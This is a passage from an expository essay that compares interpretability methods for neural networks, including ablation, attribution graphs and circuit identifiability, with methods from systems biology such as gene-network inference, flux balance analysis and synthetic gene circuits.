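Language models can compensate for damage too, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the "hydra effect". *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effect: removing one attention head often makes other heads compensate. A head can therefore contribute a lot directly yet seem unimportant when researchers remove it.

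Self-repair resembles the response of the mice without *Rpl22*, because in both cases the remaining parts change what they do after the loss. But the model's weights stay the same, and later heads behave differently only because they receive different input. In the invented Dallas and Houston example, the attention head switched to Houston for this reason after someone removed the Dallas feature.

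Constrained patching prevents much of this because it holds the attention patterns and some of the MLP outputs fixed. It can show what a feature contributed to a particular answer, but not what the model would do if someone permanently deleted the feature. The knockdown similarly showed what *egfl7* does when the Emilins don't compensate for its loss.

Researchers also have to choose what replaces the part they remove. They might set its activity to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a different prompt. In an invented example, a feature has an activation of 4 on the prompt being studied and 3 on average, and a later feature is active only if it receives at least 2 from the first. Setting the first feature to zero switches the later one off, but setting it to its average leaves the later one on. The first feature therefore seems necessary in one experiment but not in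 the other.

In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that this problem affects published measures of a circuit's faithfulness to the full model. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Miller's group found that the scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers remove, or ablate, parts of the model. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the ablation. Later work on attribution graphs still has no fixed rule for how strong an intervention should be, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice somewhat ad hoc.

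Removing parts in pairs, as yeast geneticists do, could reveal some of the backups. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has far too many pairs of features to test them all, but the default graph for the acronym prompt in the pruning comparison has only 55 nodes, which make at most 1,485 pairs. In the Dallas graph, the obvious pair to test is the route through Texas and the shortcut around it. If either alone is enough to produce "Austin", cutting one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

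### Testing whether a model plans

Interventions are more informative when researchers say beforehand what result would count against their explanation. The study of planning by Lindsey and colleagues shows how this can change a conclusion. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the likely last word. The same change at other words had no effect, so the "green" feature wasn't simply making "green" more likely wherever it was active.

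"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen then defined planning so that an experiment could show it to be absent. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or idea that meets two conditions:

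1. The representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later than the next token.
2. The representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model might represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent it from outputting "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model could output "is" without representing Austin.

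Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if "accountant" follows. The smallest models always produced "a". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Boosting random features didn't help.

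The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, with no planning involved. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the feature now hurt as often as it helped, so the main effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". They also think it unlikely that the models treat "an accountant" as one long word, because the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "Now there is 1".

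The experiment on rhyming couplets, by contrast, met the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the original rhyme without the intervention.

To test the second, they removed the last word from both the line the model wrote when pushed towards the new rhyme and the line it had originally written. They then had the model finish each line while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed line didn't lead up to that rhyme any better than the original did. They concluded that these models choose a rhyme ahead of time but seldom write the rest of the line to lead up to it. If they had measured only the last word,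 the couplets would have looked like successful planning.

### Paths that cancel each other

A part can also seem unimportant because its effects cancel. Suppose a neuron with an activity of 2 affects the output by two routes. One multiplies its signal by 3 and the other by −3, so they contribute +6 and −6. Removing the neuron doesn't change the output, but cutting only one route changes it by 6.

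The retina relies on this kind of cancellation. Some of its cells respond to moving objects but not to the motion of the whole scene when the eyes move. All movement excites the circuit, and inhibition cancels the excitation when everything moves together. Liu and colleagues note that biologists found this mechanism decades after they had explained how the retina sharpens edges, even though it lies only two synapses further along. They think cancelling routes are hard to find because their net effect is zero.

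The method assigns a contribution to every route from input to output. In a linear network, a route's contribution is the input multiplied by all the weights along it. In other networks the multipliers change with the input, so the method adds up their effects as the input moves gradually from a baseline, such as a blank image, to its actual value. The contributions add up exactly to the resulting change in the output.

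Liu and colleagues used the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They selected a neuron that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 routes from this neuron to the score were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. For some neurons in the next layer, the individual routes were weak. Net contributions were similar in both cases, so they couldn't show whether a neuron's routes were weak or cancelled out.

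The edges in an attribution graph have signs, but researchers ignore the signs when they prune the graph. A feature that affects the output through two large routes that cancel can therefore have a high influence score, even though removing it would leave the output unchanged. The two results are consistent because the score adds up the sizes of the effects along each route, whereas removing the feature shows their net effect.

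The effect of cutting a route also depends on which other routes are intact. With *k* routes, each can be tested against 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> combinations of the others, or 524,288 combinations for 20 routes. For each of the two redundant yeast genes, there are only two cases, because the other gene is either present or deleted. Deleting A lowers growth by 0 if B is present and by 1 if B is already gone. The average, 0.5, is called the Shapley value, and it gives each gene half the credit for keeping the cell alive. In a small test network, the contributions Liu and colleagues calculated matched the Shapley values, while cutting one route in the otherwise intact network gave a different answer.

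They have applied the method to image classifiers and models of the retina, but not to language models. The method calculates contributions in the unaltered network, so it can show that two strong routes cancel, but not whether cutting one would cause a third to take over.

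## How many different circuits fit the same evidence?

More than one circuit can pass every test that researchers set. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would allow only one value for it. A problem is underdetermined when several answers fit the evidence equally well.

In an invented example, a biologist measures the activity of three genes, A, B and C, in many conditions. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) between A and C. Three wirings would produce these numbers: A → B → C, C → B → A, and one in which B regulates both A and C. More measurements of the same kind would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't favour any of the three. Deleting B would distinguish them, because only C would change in the first wiring, only A in the second, and both in the third.

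### A contest to recover gene networks

The DREAM project (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) runs contests that test how well researchers can work out networks from data. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) describes the fifth contest, DREAM5. The organisers gave teams gene activity data from *E. coli*, yeast, the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and a simulated cell, but hid the names of the genes and species. Each team returned a list of possible edges from regulators to target genes, ranked by confidence. For *E. coli*, the teams had 805 measurements of 4,297 genes and a list of 296 possible regulators, giving about 1.3 million possible edges.

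The organisers scored 29 teams' methods and six existing ones against edges that biologists knew. For *E. coli* they used 2,066 interactions with strong experimental evidence. For yeast they required evidence that the regulator binds near the gene and that evolution has conserved the binding site. They left *S. aureus* out of the scoring because biologists knew too few of its interactions.

One of the scores is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted edges that are known to be real, and recall is the share of known edges that the method finds. The area is roughly the average precision down the list of predicted edges, and a perfect list scores 1. Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012) report the scores in *TIGRESS* for their own entry, two other leading teams and two established methods.

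| Method | Simulated cell | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| ANOVerence | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| TIGRESS, as entered | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| CLR | 0.255 | 0.075 | 0.021 |
| ARACNE | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.018 |

In yeast, GENIE3 ranked a known edge above a pair with no known edge only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the "wrong" edges may be real ones that nobody has confirmed. However, Marbach and colleagues also found that the activity of a regulator's gene tends to rise and fall with that of its targets in *E. coli* but not in yeast. They suggest that yeast cells control many regulators after reading the gene, in ways that measurements of gene activity don't detect, such as modifying the protein.

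The methods also differed in which wirings they recovered. Correlation methods found feedforward loops more reliably than sparse regression methods, which did better on simple chains. Sparse regression selects regulators that each add separate information about a target. In a feedforward loop, one of the target's two regulators also regulates the other, so their activities are related and the method may drop one of them. The number of feedforward loops in an inferred network therefore depends partly on the inference method.

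The organisers then pooled the teams' lists by averaging each edge's rank. Compared with the 35 methods, the pooled list came first on the simulated cell, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Its overall score was by far the best because no single method did well on all three. Pooling worked because the methods made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Combining three different kinds of method worked better than combining three similar ones.

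Pooling can't remove a mistake that all the methods share, and they all used the same data. It also isn't always the best choice. *Improving gene regulatory network inference and assessment* reports a later comparison on simulated data in which two single methods beat the pooled network.

The organisers tested 53 new edges from the pooled *E. coli* network in the laboratory. For each edge, they added a chemical that activates the regulator and measured the target gene's activity in normal bacteria and bacteria without the regulator. The results supported 23 edges (43%). For PurR, which helps control how the cell makes the building blocks of DNA, 10 of 12 predictions held up. None of the predictions held up for RhaR, which responds to the sugar rhamnose. The original data included many conditions that affect PurR but none that tested the cell's use of rhamnose.

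Gene deletions can narrow the choice much further. In *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks*, Passemiers, Moreau and Raimondi (2022) used simulated 100-gene networks from an earlier DREAM contest, with data on the deletion of each gene in turn. Ranking edges by how far each gene's activity shifted when another was missing scored 143 on a logarithmic scale of how unlikely the result would be for a random network. Their own, far more elaborate method scored 144 with the deletion data and 3.5 without it. No method they tested scored above 8.2 without the deletion data.

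### Good predictions from loose parameters

Modellers can sometimes predict what a cell will do without knowing its wiring or parameters. *Network topology and parameter estimation* describes a later DREAM contest in which teams reliably predicted how the levels of three proteins would change under new conditions. In a separate task, no team found more than one of the three links missing from a network.

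*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) discusses a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its makers had fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points, but the plausible range for every parameter still covered more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

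An invented example with two parameters shows how this is possible. Suppose a protein's level is *k*₁ × *k*₂, and the data show that it is 6. The parameters could be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or 60 and 0.1. With all three pairs, a drug that halves *k*₁ would reduce the level to 3. But the fitted model can't reliably predict the effect of a drug that sets *k*₂ to exactly 1, because the level would become 1, 2 or 60, depending on the pair.

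Gutenkunst and colleagues call a model sloppy if some combinations of its parameters hardly affect its behaviour while others affect it strongly, with no clear gap between the two groups. They examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, and all were sloppy. Even 100 ideal data points per parameter would leave many parameters in most of these models uncertain by more than 100%. The team therefore advises modellers to focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

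Poorly constrained parameters can also leave the wiring uncertain, because an edge with a strength of zero is the same as no edge. *Identification of neutral biochemical network models from time series data* notes that, in one class of models, different parameter values that produce the same behaviour can represent different networks. In the lobster simulations too, six of the seven connections were each absent from some of the working circuits.

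### Forty-five thousand readings of a small network

Interpretability researchers know every weight in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this access is enough to rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

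They listed every possible circuit in this network and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to read the neurons in each of the 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values had to follow from the gates before them. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways because its activity can take more than two values. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the cut-off at 1.5. Both interpretations are valid if the labels of the other neurons make up for the information each interpretation leaves out.

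Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms, each a way of building XOR from simpler gates, and looked for them in the network. To test a match, they set some neurons to the values those neurons had on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching one or the other to the neurons.

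As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the team added. When the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. If a network has two parallel routes to its answer, each may work alone and both are real, like a gene and its backup.

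The usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

### Is it a circuit for this task?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can compare the circuits they get from different prompts, tasks and methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes these comparisons in five open models with two to four billion parameters, using six tasks that include addition, logic problems and school science questions.

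They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate how much each part of a model contributes to its answer. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this separately for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single neurons within the MLPs.

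| Measure | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of components were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. The same difference appeared with RelP. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features behaved much like neuron circuits, so using features as nodes may not produce circuits that are both consistent and task-specific.

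The overlap in the last row is the number of parts the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average component overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks was 0.56, more than twice the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the *same* task. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits can fail to reveal that other circuits fit the same evidence. In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and free of unneeded parts. Some of these tests compare the circuit with random ones. The team applied the tests to six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

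Li and Subramani use a stricter random control. They draw it from outside the circuit and give it the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks, because removing enough of any model will damage it. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of sums right, but only 65% with a random set of parts removed and 20% with the addition circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is then (65 − 20) / 90 = 0.5. If the model also gets only 21% of sums right without the circuit for science questions, the "addition circuit" may consist of parts that every task needs, and the 0.5 is weaker evidence for an addition circuit than it looks. In the Donkey Kong experiment, all three games needed many of the same transistors. As with motifs, the result depends on the comparison, and comparing with a random set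 of parts doesn't show whether a part is needed for addition in particular or for every task.

Some components did seem to be task-specific. Without the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit it was compared with, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Addition was the only task with such a clear result.

Li and Subramani also consider that shared parts may be a strength of the model, since reusing them could help it handle new tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A cell likewise uses ribosomes to make nearly all of its proteins. Ribosomes belong in a full account of how a cell makes any protein, but they don't explain why it makes one protein and not another.

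### One model, different graphs

The choice of transcoder also changes a graph. Paths are shorter with cross-layer transcoders than with per-layer ones, and the chain of seven Copenhagen features appears only in the per-layer graph.

Both graphs can help show whether the model used the name of the city, but they imply different results if someone suppresses a Copenhagen feature in the middle of the chain. The later features should weaken if each feature activates the next, but not if the features at layer 1 supply all the later layers directly, as in the cross-layer graph. A researcher could settle this by suppressing the feature in the original model and letting the later MLPs recompute their outputs.

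In the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku doing addition, features such as the one for last digits 6 and 9 resemble entries in a lookup table. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a different mechanism for addition in three open models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and argued that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on it.

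A simplified version uses a circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, for the last digit. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one and a half turns and so ends at 180 degrees, the position of 5.

The two accounts may both be right, since they are about different models. They could also describe the same mechanism, because training pushes a transcoder to use few features at a time, so it would tend to divide a smooth curve into separate pieces. To test whether a model uses the curve when it computes 6 + 9, a researcher could move its internal representation of 6 halfway towards 7. If the model adds angles, the result should be halfway between the positions of 5 and 6, the last digits of 15 and 16. If it uses a table with separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 9, and nothing in between, its answer would probably jump from one to the other.

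### When are two explanations the same?

Based on these cases, one could reply to Méloux and colleagues that many rival circuits describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. The neuron that adds its inputs isn't really an OR gate or an AND gate, but both labels follow from what it does. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by counting explanations as rivals only if they simplify the network in the same way. But the two labels still count as rivals because both reduce every activity to 0 or 1, and the disagreement disappears once the researcher drops that simplification.

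To settle such disputes in general, researchers need to define when two interpretations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They can test this without stating what the interpretations are. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, and check whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variants or to that of the other model. Two activities count as close if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error.

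If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half of the time. Each round has two comparisons, one per model. If the model's own variant is closer *s* times in *n* rounds, the score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

In 20 rounds, *s* = 20 gives a score of 1, *s* = 30 gives 0.5 and *s* = 40 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written procedures for checking that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four procedures that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

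The test can therefore separate mechanisms that researchers already know to be different. But to make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to start from a published circuit and change the parts outside it. If many circuits work equally well, as in the XOR network, which parts "don't matter" depends on which circuit the researcher starts from.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the weights directly. It counts two networks as equivalent if they compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. For example, a network that computes (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*) and one that computes *x*² − *y*² have different weights, but their similarity score is exactly 1.

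Because the method covers all possible inputs, it can find changes that ordinary test data miss. The team trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on normal pictures didn't reveal the change, but comparing the weights did.

The method works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual activation functions and attention, so it can't compare current language models. It also counts two networks as the same if they compute the same function, even if they do so by different steps. To compare their mechanisms, a researcher would first have to decide which parts of the networks match, then apply the method to those parts.

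### Which differences matter

Some differences between circuits don't affect the results of any experiment. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes only which name goes with which neuron. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

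Other differences are harmless for some purposes. A single arrow can stand for seven steps if nobody plans to intervene on the steps in between. If a network has two routes to an answer, a circuit that contains one of them is correct but incomplete, and it misleads only if a researcher presents it as the whole mechanism. Individual parameters can remain uncertain as long as the prediction depends only on a combination of them that the data have fixed.

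When several circuits fit the same evidence, the explanation is undermined if they imply different results for a change that someone wants to make. Suppose a company wants to remove one ability from a model by deleting its circuit. If the circuit is like the component circuits that Li and Subramani found, deleting it will damage unrelated abilities about as much as the target ability. If two methods give circuits that share less than a quarter of their parts, the company also has no good reason to delete one rather than the other.

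When no experiment has yet distinguished between the competing diagrams, researchers can at least report how much each edge depends on their choices. Haury and colleagues ran their method thousands of times on random halves of the gene data and scored each edge by how often and how early the method selected it. A circuit diagram could similarly show, for each edge, how many of the circuits that passed the tests include it.

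## Can a diagram predict cases it was not drawn from?

Two circuit diagrams that fit the same evidence may still predict different results for an experiment nobody has done. To find out whether they do, someone has to turn each diagram into a calculation with a definite answer. Biologists did this with metabolic maps. They also built new gene circuits from diagrams to see whether living cells would behave as calculated.

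### From a metabolic map to a growth rate

Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010), in *What is flux balance analysis?*, explain how to predict growth from a metabolic map without measuring the speed of every enzyme. The method calculates the flux through each reaction, the amount of material it converts per hour. It assumes a steady state, in which the cell makes or imports each substance as fast as it uses it up. The biologist sets limits on some fluxes, such as the uptake of sugar, and chooses an objective, which for bacteria is usually growth. A computer then finds the fluxes that maximize the objective.

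An invented cell with four reactions shows how this works. The numbers show how many units of sugar and ATP each reaction adds or removes.

| Reaction | Flux | Sugar | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar uptake | *v*₁ | +1 | 0 |
| Respiration (needs oxygen) | *v*₂ | −1 | +4 |
| Fermentation | *v*₃ | −1 | +1 |
| Growth | *v*₄ | −1 | −4 |

At steady state, the gains and losses of each substance cancel:

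*v*₁ − *v*₂ − *v*₃ − *v*₄ = 0 for sugar, and

4*v*₂ + *v*₃ − 4*v*₄ = 0 for ATP.

Biologists write these equations as *Sv* = 0, where *v* is the list of fluxes and *S* holds the numbers from the table. Two equations can't determine four unknowns, so many combinations of fluxes are possible. If the cell can take up at most 10 units of sugar and has plenty of oxygen, it grows fastest by respiring half of the sugar and building new material from the other half, which gives a growth of 5. With the same limit but no oxygen, it has to ferment 8 units to make enough ATP, and growth falls to 2.

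The biologist simulates a gene deletion by setting the flux of the affected reaction to zero. Deleting fermentation in this cell has no effect when oxygen is present but is lethal without it.

For *E. coli*, Orth and colleagues set a realistic limit on glucose uptake and calculated a growth rate of 1.65 per hour with oxygen and 0.47 without. The bacteria would double about every 25 minutes at the first rate and about every 88 minutes at the second. Both predictions agreed well with experiments.

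Flux balance analysis assumes a steady state, in which nothing accumulates, so it can't predict, for example, the buildup of phenylalanine in phenylketonuria. The basic method also ignores regulation, so it may predict flux through a reaction that the cell has switched off. Several routes may allow the same growth rate, so a correct prediction of growth doesn't show which route the cell used.

### Which deletions are lethal?

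*Improved Metabolic Models for E. coli and Mycoplasma genitalium from GlobalFit* compares predictions from one *E. coli* model with the results of 1,366 gene deletions in bacteria fed on glucose.

| | Bacteria grew | Bacteria did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted growth | 1,079 | 80 |
| Model predicted no growth | 39 | 168 |

The model correctly predicted whether the mutant would grow for 91.3% of the deletions, but predicting growth for every mutant would have been correct for 82%. The model identified 168 of the 248 lethal deletions, or 68%. Its makers had already used the deletion data for the original reconstruction, so these weren't entirely new cases.

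Wrong predictions can be useful if biologists can trace them to a cause. Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data*, tested four successive *E. coli* models on mutants grown on 25 different foods. At first, accuracy seemed to fall with each new version. The latest model wrongly predicted that bacteria would grow poorly without any one of 21 genes for making five vitamins and similar compounds. For three of these compounds, the mutants did much worse after 12 generations than after five, which suggests that they had been using an inherited supply. For the other two, they probably got the compound from neighbouring bacteria. The mistake was therefore in the description of the experiment, which gave the simulated bacteria no vitamins.

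Other errors came from the map. The model treated some enzymes as backups for each other, but the real bacteria did badly without one of them. When Bernstein and colleagues corrected for the problems they had found, the downward trend in accuracy reversed.

Merzbacher, Mac Aodha and Oyarzún (2025), in *Accurate prediction of gene deletion phenotypes with Flux Cone Learning*, report that flux balance analysis correctly predicts the effect of deleting a gene for 93.5% of the genes in the latest *E. coli* model, without any training on deletion data. They also trained a classifier on 80% of the deletions, using random samples of the fluxes that each deletion still allows. It was correct for 95% of the remaining genes, without assuming that the cell maximises anything. This is an advantage in more complex organisms, where flux balance analysis is less accurate because biologists don't know what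 the cells maximise, if anything.

### Building a circuit from its diagram

Biologists can also test their understanding of a wiring diagram by building the circuit. In 2000 two teams did this in *E. coli*.

Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a toggle switch from two genes whose proteins repress each other. They expected either protein to stay abundant while it kept the other scarce. A simple model with invented numbers shows when this works. If *p* and *q* are the amounts of the two proteins, then

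d*p*/d*t* = 4/(1 + *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) − *p* and d*q*/d*t* = 4/(1 + *p*<sup>*n*</sup>) − *q*,

where *n* measures how sharply repression sets in. With *n* = 2, the circuit has two stable states, in which one protein is at 3.73 and the other at 0.27. With *n* = 1, it has only one, with both proteins at 1.56, and can't work as a switch.

The team built six versions and used chemicals or heat to switch the bacteria from one state to the other. In five versions, the bacteria stayed in the new state after the signal ended. In the sixth they did not, probably because its two repressors were too unevenly matched.

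Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built the repressilator, a ring of three genes in which each represses the next. If the first protein is abundant, the second becomes scarce and the third abundant, which brings the first down again. They calculated that the protein levels would keep oscillating only under some conditions and otherwise settle at a steady value. Oscillation was more likely if the proteins decayed about as fast as the RNA they were made from, so they added tags that made the cell destroy the proteins sooner.

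The bacteria did oscillate, with a period of about 160 minutes, but less regularly than the simplest equations predicted. Only about 40% of the cells clearly oscillated, the period varied by about 40 minutes, and sister cells drifted out of step. One likely reason was random variation in the small numbers of molecules, which those equations leave out. In 2016 Laurent Potvin-Trottier, Johan Paulsson and colleagues removed the tags and added extra DNA sites that bound one of the repressors. The same ring of three genes then oscillated far more regularly.

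### Deep learning against simple averages

Biologists can change the activity of one or two genes and measure how thousands of others respond. Several groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on data from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting these responses. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods, and found that none of the seven predicted the responses better.

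One of the simple methods predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each alone. If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units and changing gene B raises it by 3, the method predicts that changing both will raise it by 5. This method can't predict any interaction between A and B, so if a network does no better overall, there is little evidence that the network has learned how genes work together.

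For genes that nobody has changed before, the team used a linear model. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives its formula as

predicted activity = *GWP*ᵀ + *b*,

where the rows of *G* describe the genes whose activity is measured, the rows of *P* describe the genes that are changed, and *W* and *b* come from the data.

A simpler method did about as well as three established models, including GEARS, on the ten datasets in *Systema*. It averaged all the perturbed cells in the training data and predicted that average for every new gene. The prediction contains no information about the specific gene, but it can still score well if most perturbations affect cells in similar ways, for instance by slowing their growth.

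The choice of comparisons helps explain why these models had looked better earlier. In its tests on single genes, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with an older deep learning model and two simple methods. One simple method assumed that nothing would change, and the other inferred a gene regulatory network and passed the perturbation's effect along its edges. GEARS beat all three, but these tests didn't compare it with the average of the perturbed cells. The result also suggests that the inferred wiring diagram was a poor guide to new experiments.

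In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out", citing newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures.

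### From one sum to every sum

Lindsey and colleagues point out in the joint report that an attribution graph is an execution trace, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model computes *x* + *y* for any two numbers. The model might use different features for 57 + 38, and the graph for 57 + 39 wouldn't show whether those features work. Researchers usually find general algorithms, such as the proposed helix for addition, by studying many related prompts together. The joint report suggests merging graphs from several prompts as future work.

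*Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for different phrasings of one fact. The same feature may be active at different positions in each sentence, so the method adds up its scores over all positions. It discards features that move in opposite directions on different prompts, then combines the scores for each remaining feature:

combined score = (average of score<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = ½, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.25, which favours features that recur. With ρ = 2, they get 1 and 2, which favours features that matter a lot on at least one phrasing. A feature that recurs across these phrasings may still be specific to the one fact.

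*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activity. It uses graphs to trace which features contribute to a probe's score, and looks for features that recur across 100 prompts. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests that the graphs share a core of features, though possibly a small one. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, the recurring features would still be missing from at least 79%.

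### Testing circuits on new prompts

Researchers can also find a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit while the model answered 200 prompts not used to build it. The circuits made of whole components mattered on the new prompts for five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, removing the circuit did little more damage than removing random components, even though the same components recurred from prompt to prompt. For a task about who receives an object in a story, removing the neuron circuit didn't change the accuracy.

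How general a circuit looks also depends on how often a component must recur to be included. Li and Subramani's task circuits included any component that appeared in at least half of the examples. With the EAP-IG method, the components that appeared in every example made up only 38.5% of each example's circuit on average.

A circuit that passes such a test contains parts that the model needs for new prompts of the same kind. To predict the model's answer to a new sum, researchers also have to work out what those parts compute.

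He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, did this for a small network that finds shortest paths on a map of points and roads. From 18,240 connections, they extracted a circuit with 10 parameters that carries out the Bellman–Ford algorithm. At each step, the algorithm updates the distance *d* from the start to a point *v*:

new *d*(*v*) = the smallest value of *d*(*u*) + *w*(*u*, *v*) over all neighbours *u*,

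where *w*(*u*, *v*) is the length of the road between them. If a point has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with roads of length 4 and 1 leading to it, its new distance is 6, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1. The network had trained on maps of up to six points, and the team tested it on maps of up to 200.

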